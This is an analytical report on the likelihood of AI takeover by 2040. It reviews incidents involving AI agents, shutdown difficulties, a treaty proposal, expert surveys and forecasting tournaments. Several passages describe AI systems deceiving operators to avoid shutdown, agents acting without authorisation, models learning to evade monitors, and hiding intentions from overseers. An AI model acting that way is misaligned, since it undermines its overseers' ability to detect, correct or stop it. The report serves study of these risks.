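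Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said in October that the EU's binding AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. A few days later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, argued that the industry's voluntary commitments are not enough. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the scientists want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking skills and to keep a registry of serious incidents. They also want developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first.

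The registry would address a weakness exposed by the Medicare case, in which Australia depended on OpenAI to search its own records and disclose what it found. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and most of them probably could not have worked out the wider pattern themselves. But a registry would only help people notice failures, and somebody would still need the authority to make a company stop.

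Governments have moved slowly since October. The Trump administration lifted its block on American companies giving AISI early access to their models, so at least one experienced group of outside testers can look for problems before release. The Australian government is considering dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, and Kwon told its parliament that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of incidents. In the United States, Democrats will control Congress from 2027 and want new rules. They may get some Republican support, but Trump could veto any bill they pass.

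### Switching an AI system off

It is easy to shut down one AI system in one data centre. The operator ends the programs or cuts the power, and the system stops unless it has already deceived the operator or got somebody to protect it. OpenAI did something close to this without great difficulty in its September pause, which covered internal use of its most capable models as well as training. A company can also take less drastic steps, such as cutting off internet access or withdrawing an agent's permission to spend money.

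Stopping a takeover becomes much harder once copies of the AI are widespread. A trained model is a file of weights that anyone with enough chips can run. Suppose there are 1,000 copies on separate computers and the authorities have a 99% chance of finding each one. They would miss ten on average, and if the searches were independent, their chance of finding every copy would be less than one in 20,000. The remaining copies would not control the planet, but people could not safely assume that the problem was over.

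Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) try to avoid this situation altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop development before anyone builds superintelligence. The coalition would find existing AI chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

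The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as many calculations as the limit. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could keep building more capable models with the same number of calculations.

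Scher and colleagues think this is practical because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Running a copy of an existing model takes far fewer. Sixteen H100 chips have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each. The treaty might therefore prevent secret training of a superintelligence but miss small groups of chips running copies of an existing model. Scher and colleagues also expect enforcement to become harder as chips spread and more suppliers learn to make them.

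People are less willing to shut down an AI system when the economy depends on it. Suppose that hospitals, banks and electricity companies all rely on the same model, and its developer finds signs that it may be deceiving people. Shutting it down would certainly cause harm, while only some of the people making the decision would suspect a danger. Officials might reasonably ask for better evidence first, even if waiting let the system entrench itself further. Organisations could keep older models or trained staff in reserve, as hospitals keep backup generators. But these reserves cost money every year and seem useless until an emergency, so organisations facing competition would tend to cut them.

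### Do visible failures lead to corrections?

The optimists' best evidence is the response to the Hugging Face attack. The attack led OpenAI to search its records, where it found the Medicare breach. Public anger over that breach was followed by faster reporting and a promise of help for Australia's cyber defences, and Australia decided to move the portal's data to a better-protected platform. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the breach and for how the company handled it. LeCun, who did not sign the scientists' letter, regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. If he is right, engineers can keep fixing such failures as they have fixed faults in other technologies.

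Defenders also have AI. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in the company's defences within days, and defenders can run such tests on their own systems before an attacker does. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install a repair. One of the flaws OpenAI found was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the internet's software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at the time, so users remained exposed for months. AI may find flaws faster than people install repairs, which would leave plenty of targets for an attacker with similar AI.

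Optimists can also point out that people still run the power stations, ports and chip factories. As long as AI systems need those workers, even a late response could succeed.

Competition limits how long anyone can act alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Competition also affects companies that say they want to go slower. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) noted in early November that Anthropic had accelerated in 2026 despite Amodei's appeals for a slowdown. The six-week delay came afterwards, so it is too early to say whether he will get the slowdown he asked for.

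Today's responses could come too late if AI research speeds up. If it became ten times faster, which Chan and colleagues consider possible, the 12 weeks between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email would contain more than two years of progress at today's pace. An 11-day pause for repairs would still halt progress, but only at the companies that paused. Legislation that takes a year would arrive after about a decade's worth of progress.

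Concealment is a more basic problem, because people can only correct the failures they find. Correcting those failures could also give a false sense of security. If developers train models to avoid whatever a monitor catches, some models may learn to behave well and others may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, and the monitor would flag neither. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some monitors out of training, so that models don't learn to evade them.

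The optimists seem to have the better argument about clumsy failures like those of 2026. Those failures were frequent, people survived them easily, and the companies involved became more careful within months. If AI systems keep failing like this as they grow more capable, people will have many chances to learn. Catching an AI system attempting a takeover would probably also do more to bring about regulation than any open letter. But a system able to plan over years would have a reason not to give people that warning.

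## How likely do experts and forecasters say it is?

Researchers have been estimating the probability of this danger for about a decade. Most of their estimates are for extinction or some broader catastrophe, and many have no time limit, so few are directly about an AI takeover by 2040.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys, which ask people who have published at leading AI conferences for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 1,321 of whom answered this version of the question. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers.

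According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 median was 5%, but it was 10% when the question asked specifically about people's inability to control AI. The narrower question should not have produced a higher figure, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual was being inconsistent, but the gap shows how much wording can affect the result. In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how they were asked, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

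AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, according to figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey.

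AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Those who ignored the invitation may have been less worried than those who replied. But the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Some of the loudest warnings come from those companies. The answers also predate the break-ins of 2026.

This is the survey question closest to takeover, because it counts outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. However, it also counts extinction caused by people who misuse AI, and the version with medians of 5% and 10% sets no deadline.

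A smaller, more recent poll points the same way. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, as Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use by people and 28.2% chose economic and political effects, both ahead of misalignment. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 30.4% found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These last answers are hard to convert into a probability of disaster, because "somewhat plausible" is not a precise percentage and a major risk may not lead to disaster.

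Researchers can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about other things. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern about AI. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

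Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about extinction than most.

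### A tournament and a panel

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments and could then revise their numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the specialists' estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. The superforecasters' estimate was roughly a tenth of that. The two groups had months to persuade each other, so misunderstandings alone probably can't explain the gap.

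In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can change their answers in the next round. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks would cause by late 2030. They gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions. This category covers abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, whether a person misuses them or the AI system goes wrong by itself.

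That is a high number for five years, but the panel's definition of a catastrophe was much milder than extinction or takeover. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count. The COVID-19 pandemic met that standard several times over without ending human control of the planet. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* simplified the panel's estimates when it reported a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years. The panel gave at least 10% to each of 18 separate risks, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would normally be higher than 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

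### What individuals have said

Personal estimates get more attention than surveys, and they often change as people repeat them. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports Hubinger's September estimate as more than 10% within the next decade, but the summary above the article refers to "this decade". Hubinger's period runs to 2036, while this decade ends in 2030 at the latest. Spreading the same 10% over four years would more than double the yearly risk.

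Hinton's remark to the BBC that same week gave the same number for the same event and period as Hubinger's post, so he may have been endorsing a figure already in the news rather than giving a separate estimate. In a public question session with METR in June 2024, he had said that his independent impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to between 10% and 20% because other well-informed people were less worried.

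Christiano has distinguished between the outcomes more carefully than most. In April 2023 he put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. Even if every takeover counts as such damage, takeovers make up less than half of the 50%. By September 2026 he was more alarmed, writing that there is a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (reported in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He did not give a probability for this.

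Some estimates apply only if a certain kind of AI is built. Irving gives a 50% chance that superintelligent AI would kill humanity if someone created it, and he has described this as his personal uncertainty. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. A person could accept either view and still think extinction by 2040 unlikely, if they expected superintelligence to arrive later or governments to prevent it.

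Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, declined in 2022 to give a single number for AI takeover. For a scenario in which someone develops extremely capable AI very soon, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of a takeover below 10% or above 90%. That range expresses his uncertainty more honestly than a single percentage would, but it rules out very little.

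Few people have explained how they reached their figure. Bengio partly explained his in July 2023, when he gave about a 20% chance of catastrophe. He started with a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and thought it more likely than not that AI systems or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives at least 25%, so he must have included something that lowers the result, such as a successful defence.

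At the extremes, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the risk over the next hundred years at between 99.9% and 99.999999%, and LeCun has said that an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out than AI is. The table compares the main estimates.

| Who | When stated | Event | Deadline | Probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Survey |
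| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Survey |
| Specialists (FRI) | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | About 3% | Tournament |
| Superforecasters (FRI) | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Roughly a tenth of that | Tournament |
| Expert panel (Saeri and colleagues) | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% for the worst-rated risk | Delphi |
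| Hinton | June 2024 | Existential catastrophe | None | 10–20%, or over 50% before allowing for other people's views | Judgement |
| Hinton | 2025 | AI takeover | None | 10–20% | Judgement |
| Hinton | September 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Judgement |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Judgement |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | Judgement |
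| Irving | October 2026 | Extinction, if someone builds superintelligence | None | 50% | Judgement |
| Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover | None | About 20% | Judgement |
| Christiano | April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after powerful AI | About 50% | Judgement |
| Bengio | July 2023 | Catastrophe | None | About 20% | Rough calculation |
| Yampolskiy | 2024 | Existential catastrophe | Within 100 years | 99.9% or more | Judgement |
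| LeCun | By April 2024 | Extinction | None | Below 0.01% | Comparison with an asteroid |

None of the rows gives the chance of a takeover by 2040. Only two are specifically about takeover, Hinton's from 2025 and Christiano's 20%, and neither has a deadline. The tournament figures and the September 2026 figures from Hinton and Hubinger are about extinction and have deadlines. Irving's and LeCun's are also about extinction but have no deadline. The AI Impacts rows mix extinction with disempowerment. Amodei's figure could cover almost any terrible outcome, including a dictatorship that uses AI.

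### Adjusting a figure to 2040

An estimate with a different deadline can be converted to 2040 if we make an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If somebody gives a probability p for the next t years, the probability for the next T years is then

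1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years, for example, means a risk of about 1% a year. Over the fourteen years to the end of 2040, the total risk is about 14% (1 − 0.9^1.4). A one-in-three risk over ten years becomes about 43% over fourteen.

The formula never gives a risk above 100%, because it counts the event in a later year only if it has not happened already. Multiplying by 1.4 gives nearly the same answer for small risks, but it would turn an 80% risk into 112%.

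The formula also shows how much a misquoted deadline can matter. Hubinger's 10% becomes about 14% by 2040 if he means ten years, but about 30% if he means only the rest of this decade. Both ends of Yampolskiy's range are practically certain, but over fourteen years, 99.9% in a century becomes 62%, while 99.999999% becomes 92%. It is hard to believe that anyone has enough evidence to choose between the two century figures, so the conversion makes the difference look far more meaningful than it probably is.

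A constant hazard rate suits dangers such as asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one year as in the next. But most people who fear an AI takeover expect little danger until AI becomes far more capable than humans, and a lot of danger soon afterwards. On this view, the risk by 2040 depends mainly on whether superintelligence arrives by then.

Three imaginary forecasters show how much this can change. Each gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 and thinks any catastrophe would come immediately after superintelligence arrives.

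| | Superintelligence by 2036 | Superintelligence by 2040 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Catastrophe by 2036 | Catastrophe by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it early | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Unsure when | 50% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| Expects it late | 12.5% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 40% |

The formula would give all three forecasters 14%, because their 10% estimates alone don't show how their views differ. The first thinks humanity will be safe if it is still here in 2036, so the next four years add no risk. The third thinks superintelligence is very dangerous but will probably take more than ten years to build, so most of the risk before 2040 falls in the last four years.

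Estimates for a whole century don't show how much of the risk falls before 2040. If the risk were the same every year, the tournament specialists' 3% by 2100 would imply only about 0.5% by 2040. But if they expected the danger to come with superintelligence, and superintelligence to arrive in the 2030s, nearly all of the 3% could fall before 2040.

The formula needs a value for t, so it can't be applied to an estimate with no deadline, such as Irving's 50%. Turning that into a figure for 2040 would require a separate estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who saw a 60% chance of it arriving early enough for the result to be clear by 2040 could multiply the two and get 30%, but the 60% would be that person's own estimate.

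Some comparisons need no assumption about timing, because a later deadline cannot lower the probability. Hubinger must therefore give more than 10% for 2040, whereas the specialists' answer for 2040 could not have been above 3% in 2022, and the superforecasters' could not have been above a few tenths of a per cent. They therefore disagree about extinction even after allowing for their different deadlines, though they might have agreed more closely about takeover.

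### Forecasts made for 2040 itself

In the autumn of 2023, Elon University asked technology experts how AI would change life by 2040. Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, received answers from 328 people. Of these, 166 wrote responses to the main question, which asked what people would gain and lose but not how likely a takeover was. Rainie and Anderson did not draw a random sample, and they call the exercise a nonscientific canvassing.

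A few of the answers are as stark as anything from September 2026. The university's Imagining the Digital Future Center printed a comment from an unnamed researcher in deep learning and AI safety at a leading Western European university: "I expect humanity to be extinct by 2040." An analyst in California thought the most likely outcome was that uncontrollable AI would kill everyone by then. Matthew Belge, a product designer, wrote that humanity "may be extinct by 2040", but the dangers he described were weapons, manipulation and social unrest, so he may have had human misuse in mind. Jaak Tepandi, a professor emeritus at Tallinn University of Technology, instead expected major conflicts to begin between alliances of people and groups that included AI systems or consisted entirely of them.

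These three answers, which described extinction as possible or likely, make up about 2% of the written answers. Respondents were never asked for a probability and may have left one out, so this share doesn't measure the danger or how common the fear was. Many more respondents wrote about people abusing AI. Rainie and Anderson report that a large share said their first concern was not that AI would "go rogue". Some feared that people would lose skills and stop making decisions for themselves, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to an attack. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good by 2040 in areas such as privacy, inequality, warfare and elections, but more than half also expected mostly good effects in areas such as health care and the economy.

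According to Sarma and colleagues, the median expert on FRI's panel expected AI to have had an effect by 2040 comparable to that of a "technology of the century". That forecast concerns the size of AI's impact, and electricity would probably also qualify. The experts disagreed widely even on a much narrower question. In 2025, FRI asked them whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis reported in November 2026 holds up, AI had at least a large part in solving one of these problems about fourteen years before the deadline.

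### The answers of 241 language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, using the wording of the 2023 survey. Each model had to give a probability, a range that it was 90% confident contained the right value, the most likely cause and a short explanation. He repeated every query five times and averaged the answers.

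The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the human researchers in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. In 88% of the answers, the models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, ahead of an AI race, accidents within organisations and malicious use.

Kauk doesn't think the models reached nearly the same number independently, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 experts who had studied the matter separately. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include the survey question and its published results, and their developers then trained them further in similar ways. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations, and may have influenced others without being mentioned. The models may therefore have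 reproduced something like an average of what people have written. Kauk warns that they could give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people.

The models' median also matches the researchers' median in the latest AI Impacts survey. This doesn't confirm either number, just as a second newspaper doesn't confirm a story it copied from the first. Human estimates have a milder form of this problem. Hinton's 10–20% already takes other people's opinions into account, so averaging it with their estimates counts some of those opinions twice.

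Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. When models reasoned for longer, their best guess barely changed, but the upper end of their range rose. A more capable model might have information about its own abilities that a weaker one lacks, or it might just be better at recalling what worried researchers have written. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although their estimates were closer together. Kauk suggests investigating this further by leaving published estimates out of a model's training data and seeing whether it still gives a similar answer.

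## Why do the estimates differ so much, and whose record is better?

The estimates might differ because alarmed and sceptical people have never properly listened to each other. FRI tested this explanation twice, in its 2022 tournament and in a smaller, more intensive project the following spring.

The tournament had 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half specialists. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with others of their own type, and finally joined mixed groups, where they could argue with the other side and forecast again. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither side materially changed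 the other's views.

This is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it sounds. The participants had to answer dozens of questions about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI, and some later said they had little energy left by the time the mixed groups met. FRI designed the second project to give the argument about AI a better chance.

### Eight weeks of argument

For the second project, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people, who worked together in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant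 spent 31.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions whose answers might change their minds. Most of the sceptics also attended three sessions where they could question experts on AI risk, including one from DeepMind.

After all this, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants persuaded each other even less than these small changes suggest. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and a fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover.

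That participant could do so because the project defined an existential catastrophe very narrowly. Apart from extinction, it counted only a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Rule by AI systems over a large and comfortable population would not count, so the estimates do not measure how much the two sides disagreed about takeover. They still disagreed widely about a less extreme disaster. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 1% for the median sceptic.

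Adversarial collaborations, in which opponents investigate a question together, often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the others said it was complicated. So the AI sceptics and their opponents may have been no more stubborn than academics usually are.

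### What they still disagreed about

Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with median estimates of 90% and 88% respectively. If only AI of that kind could cause an existential catastrophe, the sceptics' 0.12% implies a risk of about 0.13% once it exists, and the concerned group's 20% implies about 23%. Dividing one median by another is crude, but expectations of slower progress towards this kind of AI clearly can't explain the gap.

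They disagreed much more about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This question is closer to one about takeover than most in this field, though it also covers people willingly handing over that power. Even the typical concerned participant in 2023 expected the displacement to happen after 2040.

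The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to at least one of several terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Much of the disagreement about this century is therefore about timing. The rest is about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

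The sceptics also tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. In the comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one reader suggested that this difference was unavoidable, because sceptics can point to history, while anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even if there is a reason for their length.

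But it isn't obvious which side's argument depends on more steps. The concerned group began the summary of its own position by claiming that many things have to go right for humanity to avoid extinction. If that is right, the optimists' prediction depends on a long chain of successes. A third reader noticed that the sceptics left this point out when they summarised the concerned position. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but the sceptics may have missed an important one.

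### Would more evidence bring them together?

The team and participants came up with about 250 questions about events before 2030 whose answers might reduce the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

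A single answer could still change someone's mind a great deal. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring discovery by 2030. The discovery would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, these average to 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). The average has to match her current estimate, because if she expected the evidence to make her less worried on average, she should be less worried already.

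The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. The break-ins of 2026 are at least partly that kind of demonstration, though nobody has shown that those agents would have resisted being shut down, which is the more worrying part of the METR question. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would be easy.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers would do so only for good reasons. But it might also keep a whole group from changing its view for years, because everyone is waiting for someone else to do it first.

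### The arguments of podcast guests

In *Why They Disagree* (first posted December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing anybody together. They had language models go through nearly eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, stated or unstated. The models then identified where optimistic and pessimistic arguments contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a root of the disagreement only if resolving another one would not remove it.

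For existential risk, this produced 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions. The table compares how often each type of premise appeared in those arguments with how often it was a root of the disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
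| Value: what is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests often discussed current facts but disagreed about them relatively little. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. According to the models' analysis, the two disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether people could recover from a serious failure, and whether the history of successful countermeasures applies to dangers that allow no second chance.

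The method has weaknesses. Guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. The analysis also used models from companies with a stake in the debate. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they checked only the first stage of the work.

Still, Koçak and colleagues reached much the same conclusion as FRI in a very different way. Their result is mildly encouraging, since research can in principle settle questions about causes, and forecasts can eventually be checked against events. FRI's experience suggests this might not happen by 2030.

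### How wording changes the answers

Some estimates differ because people are answering different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides you haven't seen. If someone asks how confident you are that a star *will* come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If someone asks whether a star *could* come up, 4/6 is reasonable, because all three unseen sides might have stars. Two people with the same information about AI might differ by a similar factor if one reports what she has positive reason to expect and the other reports what he can't rule out.

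The 2023 AI Impacts survey seems to show such effects. Its question about losing control of AI may have produced the higher median because naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also asked another group the general question with a 100-year deadline, and the median was 5%, the same as without a deadline. Researchers may think nearly all the risk falls within a century, or 5% may be what many people say when they think something is unlikely but worth worrying about.

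Wording may also help explain the 69-year gap between the same survey's two medians for full automation. The time needed to adopt the machines, which Sarma and colleagues mention, shouldn't have made much difference, because respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. A likelier explanation is that the question with the later median, about automating every occupation, followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon. These may have reminded respondents of difficulties that are easy to overlook when considering "tasks" in general.

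The format of an answer can matter even more than the question. When FRI surveyed members of the public alongside its tournament, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, rather than in percentages. This may be because people tend to see percentages in election forecasts and long odds in lotteries, so the two formats suggest very different ranges of answers. The effect is probably smaller among specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers, but FRI did not test this.

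Researchers can also misreport their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on its expert panel after a critic found an error related to one question. On that question, panellists predicted how the panel would later judge AI progress, which is different from predicting the progress itself. The comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction.

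### Who gets asked

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 shows how strongly selection can affect an estimate. The speaker was Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, and a book with that title is unlikely to attract many sceptics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70% among the 89 attendees who answered both before and after. Soares wrote the paper with the physicist Greg Kestin, who moderated the discussion.

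Before the event, people who had heard little about AI risk were about as worried as those who had heard a great deal, perhaps because worried people were more likely to attend. After it, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs and two lowered them. The experts may have seen through weak arguments, or they may just have heard the arguments before.

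Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removes one of the main reasons to expect a good outcome. Their audience's 50% and the AI researchers' 5% therefore come from different people answering different questions.

The 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority allows a better comparison, because several polls used the same wording. Before the event, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed with it, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The dates differ, but the gap between the two Harvard groups is hard to explain unless people who already agreed with the statement were more likely to attend.

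Expert samples have the same problem. People who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to become AI safety researchers and perhaps less likely to work on making AI more capable. About 42% of the specialists in FRI's tournament, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members have long worried about AI. In the follow-up project, the team chose participants because they disagreed, so the large gap between the groups doesn't show how much experts disagree in general.

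### Who gains from an estimate

People with something to gain make both kinds of claim. Warnings can advertise a company's product, attract donors to an organisation that campaigns against extinction, or bring an author readers. Soares, for instance, was measuring how well his own talk had worked.

Reassurance can be just as profitable. A company that expects to sell shares has reason to tell investors and regulators that its systems are under control. A government that relies on AI for economic growth has reason to believe that claim. LeCun has spent years working on an alternative to language models, so he benefits professionally if people think language models are a dead end, although he held this view long before the present dispute.

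Besides money, concern for reputation may influence the estimates. One commenter on FRI's project argued that AI safety researchers have more at stake than superforecasters, because the researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. That seems fair, but superforecasters also have a reputation to protect. They built it partly by not getting carried away by dramatic stories, so they may be reluctant to endorse one as dramatic as an AI takeover.

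Prizes for accuracy can correct some of these biases, and the 2022 tournament offered them for questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. Prizes work badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect one for predicting it, or to criticize a forecaster who had put the risk at 0.1%. If humanity survives, that won't prove an estimate of 10% wrong.

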